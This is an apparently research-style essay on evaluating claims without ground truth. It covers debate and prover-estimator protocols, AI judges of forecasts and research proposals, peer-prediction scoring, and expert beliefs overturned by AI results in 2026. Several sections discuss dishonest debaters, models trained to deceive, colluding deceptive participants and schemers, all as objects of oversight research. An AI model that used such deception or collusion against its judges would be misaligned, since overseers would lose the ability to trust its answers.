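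A judge might recognise the dishonest argument in this example, since the honest argument is so much simpler. The physics debates worried Barnes and Christiano more, because the honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. One honest argument already had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. At the last steps, the debaters' probabilities were never further apart than 100% and 96%, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

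Dishonest debaters can produce such arguments fairly systematically. They pick a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong, then argue for that claim in the same way. After many rounds, a debater with a false answer is likely to be relying on several substantial false claims without knowing which ones are false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on an argument only if checking random steps would probably reveal any flaw. The argument must be short enough to check, or robust enough that its conclusion holds despite a few mistakes.

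### Estimating how likely each step is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states how likely it is to be right.
2. The prover splits the argument into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives each claim a probability.
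4. The prover chooses one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
5. They split that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a human can judge.

The prover earns points by finding an error in the estimates and correctly naming its direction. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose a false answer rests on ten steps, all of which must be true. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the answer a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 0.9. The prover picks a step, says that 0.9 is too low, and the judge checks it. If the step is true, the prover gains 0.1. If it is false, the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is

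0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover knows the judge will probably find the step true, but the estimator has already accounted for that. Under the older rules, a prover with the same argument would win whenever the opponent challenged one of the nine true steps.

The new rules create a problem for honest provers. If all ten steps are true, a dishonest estimator can give the same estimates and deny the answer completely. The prover can correctly call any one of the estimates too low, but will gain only 0.1. With a hundred steps, the estimator could say 0.99 for each, and the prover would gain only 0.01.

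The proof that honest provers win therefore assumes that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its steps can change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. When ten steps must all be true, an error of 0.1 in each can overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 10. For a hundred such steps, ρ is 100.

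Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 whether there are 30 studies or 3,000. The method suits accumulated evidence like this much better than an argument that fails if any step is wrong. For mathematical steps, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

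They prove that an honest prover can win with a stable argument if the prover also knows the correct answer to every smaller claim that might come up. They also prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover from profiting on average, even if the argument is unstable, without needing much more computing power than the prover. But the computing power needed to make the estimates rises steeply with the number of claims in each round, so each round can have only a few. When no stable argument exists, the rules tend to reject true answers along with false ones.

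The rewards also weaken as debates get longer. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With ρ equal to 4 and five rounds, that is on the order of 1,000 debates. The results are purely mathematical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem that came from a faulty definition of stability.

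They also leave open how to handle the human judge's systematic errors. A debate about vaccine deaths might end with the claim that, without vaccines, people would have kept avoiding crowds through 2021. Nobody can look that up, so the judge has to give an opinion. Suppose the estimator believes the claim with probability 0.3 but knows that the judge will accept it with probability 0.8. If the estimator says 0.3, the prover can call it too low and gain 0.5 on average, so the estimator does best to say 0.8.

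## AI models as judges of other models' answers

A human judge with predictable errors can undermine even a well-designed debate. AI models are an alternative that costs less per verdict, and developers release stronger ones every few months, though a stronger model is not always a better judge. The evidence that AI models judge well is encouraging for questions whose answers someone can look up, but weak for questions that call for judgment.

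### Looking up what happened

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested AI judges on questions with resolved outcomes. In autumn 2025 their AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about what would happen by the end of the year, such as whether New Zealand would recognise the State of Palestine. In January 2026 other agents searched the web and resolved each question as yes, no or void.

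Three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged every question. Two had identical instructions, and the third had different ones. They disagreed on 131 questions, which then went to an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

To measure the agents' accuracy, Bosse and colleagues paid an expert forecaster to resolve 100 randomly chosen questions. Judged against the expert's answers, the agents made four errors: one false yes, one false no, and two failures to declare a question void. The estimated error rate was 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert took 13 minutes per question on average, so resolving all 1,499 questions at that pace would have taken about 325 hours.

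Errors this rare give a forecaster little reason to misreport. If 29 of the 100 claims were true, the same share as in the full set, the agents rejected about 3.4% of true claims and accepted about 1.4% of false ones. A forecaster who believes 0.7 would do best to report 0.68. Two errors are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the incentive to misreport is far smaller than with the judge for whom the best report was 0.59.

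On some kinds of question, though, the agents' errors were predictable. They had trouble with data that appears only after someone fills in a search form, with long PDFs, and with showing that something had not happened. The Gemini agents wrongly answered a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists, because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. If a forecaster scored by such a judge expects an obscure event to happen without press coverage, their best forecast is "no".

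The choice of model mattered here. Another question asked whether a government web page would list certain grants during a fixed period. Gemini checked the current page, found that it had been updated within the period, and gave an answer. Depending on its instructions, Opus 4.5 either found archived copies from the right dates or concluded that it could not verify the answer. Opus was responsible for all five questions that the system declared void, and the Gemini agents alone would have voided none.

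But Opus judged only the questions on which the three Gemini agents disagreed, so it did not judge any question on which all three made the same mistake. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third on about 100.

The accuracy figure also comes from unusually well-defined questions. The agents drafted 14,073 questions, and the researchers kept only those that other AI agents rated as clear, worthwhile and "very certainly" resolvable by an AI agent.

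### Choosing between research proposals

No outcome can show which of two research plans is better until someone carries them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models make the same choices between plans as experienced researchers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

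For the final test, Baig and colleagues chose 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident after the discussion. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. Scores from researchers outside the discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues treat as human performance. The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the correct proposal 60% of the time. The other 18 scored within the range expected from guessing.

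Even 60% is weak evidence with so few pairs. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one scored 60% or more. Fable 5's result is probably more than luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning effort. No other model improved with effort in both formats tested.

General ability did not predict success. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models at practical tasks, and both scored near chance. But each model's margin of error is about ten points, too wide for a reliable ranking.

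*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests models on research tasks with measurable results. The models design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI agent does the coding. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts by human experts. Frontier models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. These results are compatible with models' poor scores on TASTE, because designing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals. But they suggest that the poor scores reflect more than a general lack of research ability.

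Baig and colleagues identified two reasons for the poor scores. First, the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points when both proposals answered the same one, though there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5's judgments matched the researchers' on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

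Reversing the order in which models saw the proposals also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a similar test with 502 questions, counts an answer as correct only if the model gives it in both orders.

The wording of the instructions can also change a judge's standards. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on whether research proposals are methodologically sound with experts' labels. With standard instructions, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, approved every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4% of unsound ones. With stricter instructions, it rejected 55.6% of unsound proposals but approved only 74.4% of sound ones. Suppose a reporter believes that a proposal is sound with probability 0.7 and is scored against the judge's verdict. The report with the best expected Brier score is 0.98 under the standard instructions and 0.65 under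 the strict ones.

### Are the researchers' preferences correct?

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and the researchers often disagreed with each other. Before any discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised that figure by discarding the less certain judgments:

| Judgments compared, for proposals answering the same question | Agreement with researchers outside the discussion |
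|---|---|
| All judgments, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

The last row rests on only 18 pairs. Judgments made with weak or medium confidence stayed close to chance even after discussion.

If each pair has a right answer, and the researcher who labelled it and the one who checked it are equally accurate and make independent errors, then 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A judge who never made a mistake would then score only about 87% on TASTE. The labels are less accurate than that if the researchers share some errors, which is quite possible because the ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre.

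Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, which only doing the research could settle. In 21%, they disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility, and probably no result would settle that.

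Carrying out the proposals and judging the results, a form of deferred evaluation, might produce a better answer key. *rTaste* (2026), a study of the experiments that AI agents propose, notes that verdicts on research ideas can change once someone has carried out the ideas. A judge would still have to decide which results mattered.

Readers who commented on *TASTE* also questioned its comparison with human performance. One pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models had not. One of the paper's authors agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is less time than the expert who checked Bosse and colleagues' resolutions took to look up a fact.

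Giving models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others. The models' explanations showed that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. That is a sensible way to predict a judge's preferences, but it does not help determine which proposal is better.

### Using one answer to predict another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid asking a model which answer is better. They adapt peer prediction to language models, taking advantage of the fact that a language model can assign a probability to any piece of text. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Each round of scoring then has three roles:

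1. The source is the participant whose answer receives a score.
2. The target is another participant, whose answer the expert has to predict.
3. The expert is a separate model. It gives the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's answer.

The source's score is

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

The source's score is positive if its answer helped the expert and negative if it misled them. For example, if the target's answer becomes twice as likely, the source scores 0.69. Every participant takes turns as source and target with every expert, and the scores are added up. Targets earn nothing, but participants don't know which role they have in a given round, so they have no reason to answer differently as a target.

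The expert can also receive a score, the sum of the two logarithms. Because the logarithmic score is proper, the expert does best by stating its real probabilities. The researchers didn't need this score in their experiments because they assumed the experts were honest and used only small ones.

Take again the list on which half the claims are true and each participant has a clue that is right 80% of the time. An expert who knows this gives each possible answer a probability of 0.5. After a source says yes, the expert raises the probability that the target will say yes to 0.68. A source with a yes clue can therefore expect

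- for an honest yes: 0.68 × ln(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.5) = 0.07
- for a false no: 0.32 × ln(0.68/0.5) + 0.68 × ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.21

An answer that tells the expert nothing scores zero. The score therefore penalises lies and gives no credit for evasion.

### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they start from the same beliefs about how likely each combination of honest answers is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward on average, though participants who all swapped yes and no would get the same reward if the experts knew about the swap. The organiser doesn't need to know the prior, because the expert supplies the probabilities.

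The shared prior is a strong assumption, because developers train models on different data. A second theorem replaces it with a large and varied group. It assumes that the priors of participants and experts are random draws from one population and don't differ too much. Let n be the number of participants and m the number of experts. With probability at least 1 − δ, no model can expect to gain more than ε by lying alone if both n and m are at least

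(16 × (I + L) / ε) × ln((I + L)/ε + A/δ)

Here A is the number of possible answers, I is the limit on how much one answer can change the probability of another, and L is the limit on how far two models' priors can differ. Both limits are on a logarithmic scale. For a yes-or-no question with I + L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 626 participants and 626 experts. Qiu and colleagues' training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the formula can't be used to support its results.

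Both theorems concern honesty, and an honest model can still be wrong. The score depends on how well one answer predicts other answers, and the formula doesn't include the correct answer. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can help an expert predict the answers of less informed targets, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make. But if most participants make the same mistake, an answer that repeats it may predict their answers as well as a correct answer would, or better.

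### Restoring a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions with known answers, in subjects from mathematics to law. They used those answers only to measure accuracy afterwards.

The training experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers first trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. To try to undo the damage, they had four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive, answer each question. An expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers, and the researchers trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer high-scoring ones to low-scoring ones.

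This method recovered most of the lost accuracy. The researchers also tried the usual alternative, in which a judge model reads each answer and rates its quality. Training on those ratings recovered less accuracy, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The result is impressive for such a small expert, but it comes from a model that the researchers had deliberately made deceptive. Three of the four copies that supplied answers had no instructions to deceive. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can restore truthfulness, but not that it can teach a model anything new.

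### Small judges and large deceivers

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave copies of the same model either honest or deceptive instructions and checked whether the scores distinguished the two. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction worked even when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew. They found the same pattern with a model that ordinary training on human approval had made misleading.

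Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who understands little relies on the witness more than a capable juror, who can work out most of the answer alone. Honest testimony therefore helps the weaker juror more and false testimony does more harm, so the gap between the scores for honest and false testimony is wider.

The advantage depends on keeping the expert small. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

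| Parameters of the judge or expert | Direct judging | Peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.36 billion | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 billion | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 1 billion | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 billion | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| 7 billion | 0.24 | −0.16 |

Larger models were generally better at judging answers directly. In peer prediction, however, the largest expert gave wrong answers higher scores on average than right ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low. That accounts for the small correlations but doesn't explain why some were negative.

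The choice of expert model also mattered, in ways that size doesn't explain. Depending on the pairing of expert and participant, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The researchers suggest testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best. This works only if those questions resemble the ones without known answers.

Results varied widely by subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Questions that no outcome will settle, such as the effect of a past policy, often have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics, so they may not resemble the questions on which scores tracked accuracy.

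### When the participants deceive together

The theorems show only that a single model can't gain by lying while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues call collusion a hard problem that needs more research. In their tests with four Llama participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were.

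A smaller expert, with 0.36 billion parameters, did better. It still rewarded honesty more than deception when two of the four participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. In a separate comparison, the researchers switched one participant from deceptive to honest and left the others unchanged. With the small expert, the switch raised that participant's reward overall, even when most of the others were deceptive, so a single model would have had a reason to become honest in that setting.

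The participants in these tests deceived because they were instructed to. Models trained together on the same reward could come to give the same false answers without coordinating. Using participants from different developers makes this less likely, and Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction still worked with three honest and three deceptive models from different families. But models from different developers may still make the same mistakes.

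### Mistakes that the judge and the reporter share

Suppose an AI judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. One model it evaluates is right on 90%, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's. The two agree on 74% of questions, since both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 2%. A second model is a copy of the judge. It is right on 80% of questions but agrees with the judge on all of them, so it gets the higher score.

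The second model can match the stronger one without being a copy of the judge. If it is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the judge's, both will be wrong on 4% of questions and they will agree on 68%. If both are wrong on just 7%, they will agree on 74%, which is as often as the stronger model agrees with the judge. This can happen even when both models are honest, but training on these verdicts would reward the better model for adopting the judge's mistakes.

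*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) offers some evidence on whether newer AI judges are less biased. Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 well-known findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, 44% of the findings had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Judges' preference for longer answers had weakened, but self-preference, the tendency of an AI judge to favour its own answers, had become stronger. Self-preference is the bias that matters most when a model judges a copy of itself.

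The same study is a reason for caution about Qiu and colleagues' results, since most of their models date from 2024. A judge built from a 2026 model might not fail at the same gaps in model size.

Using several AI judges helps only if their errors differ. Drawing on 170,890 verdicts by AI judges, including many on answers in Indian languages, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that agreement among AI judges does not show that they agree with people. Bosse and colleagues found that adding a judge from a second developer exposed some of Gemini's errors, but that different models still shared some failures.

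Gemini 3 Pro also made the best forecasts in that study, with an average Brier penalty of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5, but most of the verdicts used for scoring came from Gemini 3 Pro itself. Errors it shared as forecaster and judge probably don't explain its lead. About 2% of the verdicts had yes and no reversed, which could shift the comparison by at most about 0.04. To explain the whole gap of 0.015, Gemini's probabilities would have had to be closer to those wrong verdicts than GPT-5's by about 0.38 on average, which is improbable because both models forecast from the same research. On questions without a clear answer, where judges err far more often, using one model as both forecaster and judge could determine which model looks best.

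### Higher approval without higher accuracy

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can win more approval than its answers deserve, as Mahmoud and colleagues showed in their rubric experiments. Using a stronger judge reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Developers can also inflate a score without training on the judge's verdicts. One of TASTE's authors expects AI companies to try different training methods and keep those that score well on the test. Suppose a company tries 100 methods, and every resulting model guesses at random on all 92 pairs. The best model will score about 63% on average, higher than Fable 5's score, even though none of the models can judge research.

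A fresh set of pairs would expose the lucky model, because its score would fall back to about 50%. But collecting the original judgments took about 90 hours of researchers' time, so companies may be tempted to reuse the old pairs. If the same researchers labeled the new pairs, any mistakes those researchers share would also remain in the answer key.

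## Expert beliefs that AI results overturned in 2026

There may never be an independent way to check which of two research proposals was better. But in mathematics, a proof can settle a question long after experts have formed an opinion about it, and anyone can then work out what scoring people against that opinion would have rewarded. In October 2026, an AI-written proof refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), an assumption behind much of the theory of what computers can do efficiently.

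### What the hypothesis ruled out

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a row of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Engineers can translate many problems in chip design and scheduling into this form.

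With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. But a program can skip some settings. Only one of the eight ways to set the three switches in a rule breaks the rule, so the program can try just the other seven. Repeating this reduces the work to about 1.91ⁿ steps. In August 2026 the best known method took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems. For 100 switches, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰, but each extra switch still multiplied the work by about 1.3.

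Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above 0. Under a stronger version, SETH, the work required gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as the rules name more switches.

In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the method that OpenAI's model found. Its running time is roughly 2 raised to the power

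n × (log log n) / √(log n)

up to a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction that multiplies n plays the role of c, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. That refutes ETH, and SETH with it, because SETH implies ETH.

The fraction shrinks very slowly. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant, it is 1 for 2¹⁶ switches, 1/2 for 2²⁵⁶ and 1/16 for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method tries every setting of any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, which covers every puzzle that could fit in a computer's memory. Real puzzles therefore stay hard, although anyone who believed ETH for that reason was wrong about the hypothesis.

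### What experts had said

In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them in the near future, a prediction that held for ten years.

Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, published a table of likelihoods for open problems in 2018. He gave 80% to P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) implies P ≠ NP, so a consistent forecaster can't rate ETH as more likely than P ≠ NP. Williams's Brier penalty on ETH is therefore at most 0.8², or 0.64. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018) that the remaining 20% for P = NP was "nearly 20% too high". An expert as sure of P ≠ NP as Fortnow could have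 given ETH 95%, and the Brier penalty would now be 0.90.

Suppose that experts would have put ETH at 0.9 on average just before the refutation (a figure chosen for illustration):

| Report on ETH | Penalty when scored against the experts | Penalty when scored against the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

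The order of the first, second, fourth and fifth reports is completely or almost completely reversed, and the experts give the worst score to the reporter with the best answer.

Peterman interviewed Williams for *MIT Complexity Theorist* before SETH was refuted. Williams said he was on the record as not believing SETH, which Peterman called a minority opinion. Now that SETH has been refuted, any probability below 0.5 that it was true earns a penalty below 0.25. The same probability would have earned a penalty above 0.25 if scored against a majority vote that SETH was true.

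These recorded opinions are imperfect evidence of what experts believed. Williams told Peterman that he had first given P ≠ NP about 75%, then raised it to 80% after the theorist Scott Aaronson objected. That raised the limit on his ETH penalty from 0.56 to 0.64. In a passage quoted by a Stack Exchange user, he also called the numbers "nothing too rigorous" and cared more about how the problems compared with each other. He disbelieved SETH partly as a working method, because trying to refute it gave him ideas for other results. Impagliazzo had told Williams that he and his colleagues deliberately avoided the word "conjecture". Many people who built on ETH may have found it useful without being confident that it was true.

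### What a promise to wait would have paid

Deferred evaluation would have helped a doubter only if the doubter expected a refutation before the verdict was due. Take a reporter in 2018 who gives ETH a probability of 0.3. Experts will keep saying 0.9 unless someone refutes it, in which case they will say 0. If s is the chance that someone finds a refutation in time, supposing ETH is false, the expected verdict is

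0.9 × (1 − 0.7s)

and that is also the best report:

| Chance of finding a refutation in time, if ETH is false | Best report for someone who believes 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.33 |

Anyone who shared Fortnow's 2016 view of the near future would have ranked near the top of this table. A later judging date helps because it leaves more time for evidence to appear, but it makes no difference if the later experts will have only the same arguments.

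Paying reporters only if a proof arrives, to avoid relying on expert opinion, works badly for ETH because a proof could realistically only have refuted it. Refuting ETH took a single fast method, whereas confirming it would have meant showing that no such method exists, which would also have proved P ≠ NP. Fortnow does not expect AI to settle P versus NP soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). If reports are scored only when someone refutes ETH, the penalty for a report r is always r², so even a firm believer in ETH does best to report 0. When there is only a small chance that a report will be checked, a proper score stays proper only if that chance doesn't depend on the answer.

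### Two days to change people's minds

Although Williams has won the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, he was in the minority in doubting SETH. OpenAI announced the refutation on 26 October. By 28 October, Fortnow considered it safe to assume that ETH was false, although he hadn't verified the proof.

He had good reasons. OpenAI had published a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Anthropic had released its own refutation, and two researchers had already posted simpler ones. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a still more elementary proof that appeared a month later. Henry Yuen reacted similarly when AI solved a problem he had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes the proof is correct because there is a Lean version, and expects to need some time to digest it.

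After a Lean check, people only need to judge whether the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that the program verifies a different one. A day after the ETH announcement, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result and found that it expresses the result correctly, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Reading one statement is far less work than judging a long argument, and other experts can repeat the check.

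OpenAI also asked Williams to lead an outside examination. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a China Science Daily report, he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, and the three worked without pay or confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so they helped produce a clearer one before publication. Williams had said publicly that he did not believe SETH, and the other two had proposed ETH. Those histories mattered much less than they would have on a question of opinion, because nobody had to trust any of the three.

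OpenAI's name alone had not been enough to establish an earlier claim. Live in the Future (2026) reports that one of the company's vice presidents announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of those problems, found that the model had only located published solutions. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* covers the company's May 2026 announcement of a result on Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture. This time Bloom put his name to a paper supporting the result.

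### Where the seed numbers came from

The second case concerns the origin of the elliptic curves that many websites and devices use for digital signatures. The most common curves come from a US standard adopted in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied a "seed" number for each curve, and a public formula turns the seed into the curve. Anyone could check that step, but the agency never explained how it had chosen the seeds. Some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until it found curves with a secret weakness.

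An NSA employee recalled that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from a joke phrase. Searchers therefore tried to guess the phrase, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer, which went unclaimed for three years. In October 2026 an internal Claude model took less than half an hour to find that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, as Anthropic describes in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Valsorda reproduced the result and reported it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

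Before the discovery, a careful judge would probably have accepted the recollection, since it came from someone close to the events and no better evidence was available. A reporter who gave the joke phrase a probability of 0.2 would have received a penalty of 0.64 from a judge who said yes, but only 0.04 after the discovery. More searchers or judges would not have corrected the mistake, because they all relied on the same recollection.

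No one has to trust Claude to accept the new answer. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong explanation has one chance in 2¹⁶⁰ of producing it by luck. Even after a trillion wrong explanations, the chance of having matched a given seed would be only about one in 10³⁶. If Claude had only said that the employee's memory was mistaken, Valsorda would have had to weigh that opinion against a first-hand account.

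The reproduction shows where the numbers came from. Anthropic also concludes that a deliberate weakness is now much less plausible. This is a strong inference about what the agency did and why, but nobody can confirm it by running a program.

In both cases, a more capable system helped by finding evidence that people had missed. Checking that evidence took far less ability than finding it, so people who could not have made the discovery could still confirm it.

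### The beliefs that survived

AI also confirmed many expert beliefs in the same months, though confirmed beliefs attract less attention than overturned ones. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions. Another manuscript proves that randomness adds no power to programs with very little memory. Two more proofs followed in November, one of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, and one of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains VP ≠ VNP.

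Suppose a forecaster had given 0.9 to each of these four claims and to ETH. The average penalty would be

(4 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 5 = 0.17

which beats the 0.25 for saying 0.5 every time. In general, a forecaster who always says 0.9 does better than one who always says 0.5 as long as fewer than 30% of the claims are false. Fortnow had made a similar point in 2018, when he accused colleagues who cited past surprises of choosing a few results and ignoring the many that went as expected.

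The five famous results are also not a random sample. OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it was given in that project, and the unsolved problems may differ from the solved ones. Experts also tend to neglect problems with a reputation for being hard. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that this neglect can make the reputation self-fulfilling, and he expects AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. If he is right, expert opinion is least reliable on the questions that experts have stopped working on.

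Experts were often wrong about timing even when they were right about the answer. In January 2026, Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture to take 10 to 20 years, but it took about seven months. A reporter whose pay depended on a verdict due in 2030 would have needed to forecast both the answer and its date.

### Questions that leave something to check

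Other questions could be settled the same way if their answers would have to match something fixed. Mathematical claims are the clearest examples, and computers can check a growing range of proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow explained why one obvious step about running times is complicated to write in Lean. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result he had used as an example of the difficulty. Some historical questions also qualify, such as which program produced a surviving file or which key encrypted an old message.

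The seeds had been public since 2000, so people could check whether a proposed explanation reproduced them. There is no known number of deaths prevented by vaccines against which to check an estimate, even one from a stronger AI model. Anyone with the data and code could rerun Watson and colleagues' model and get 14.4 million again, but that would only confirm the calculation. A stronger AI model might still find an arithmetic error or a lost set of death records, and people could check those discoveries.

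The value of a policy is even harder to judge. Checkable evidence could show what a programme cost and how many people used it, but its effect depends on what would have happened without it, and its value depends on how much weight each benefit deserves. Any judge, however capable, has to rely on argument or authority for those parts, and AI judges have so far done poorly at choosing between research proposals.

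A proof checker such as Lean can show that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving or how much its author contributed. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) expects researchers to word their statements about AI assistance carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once hiring committees use those statements to judge them. Recommendation letters are already as positive as their writers can make them without lying. A group of theorists proposes that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test in person how well the candidate understands them. The test would expose someone who can't explain their own proof, but the committee would still have to decide whether the proof mattered.

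## Promises to judge an AI's honesty later with stronger tools

AI companies could keep records of what their models do and judge the models' honesty later, when better tools exist. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) proposes paying an AI for cooperation on this basis.

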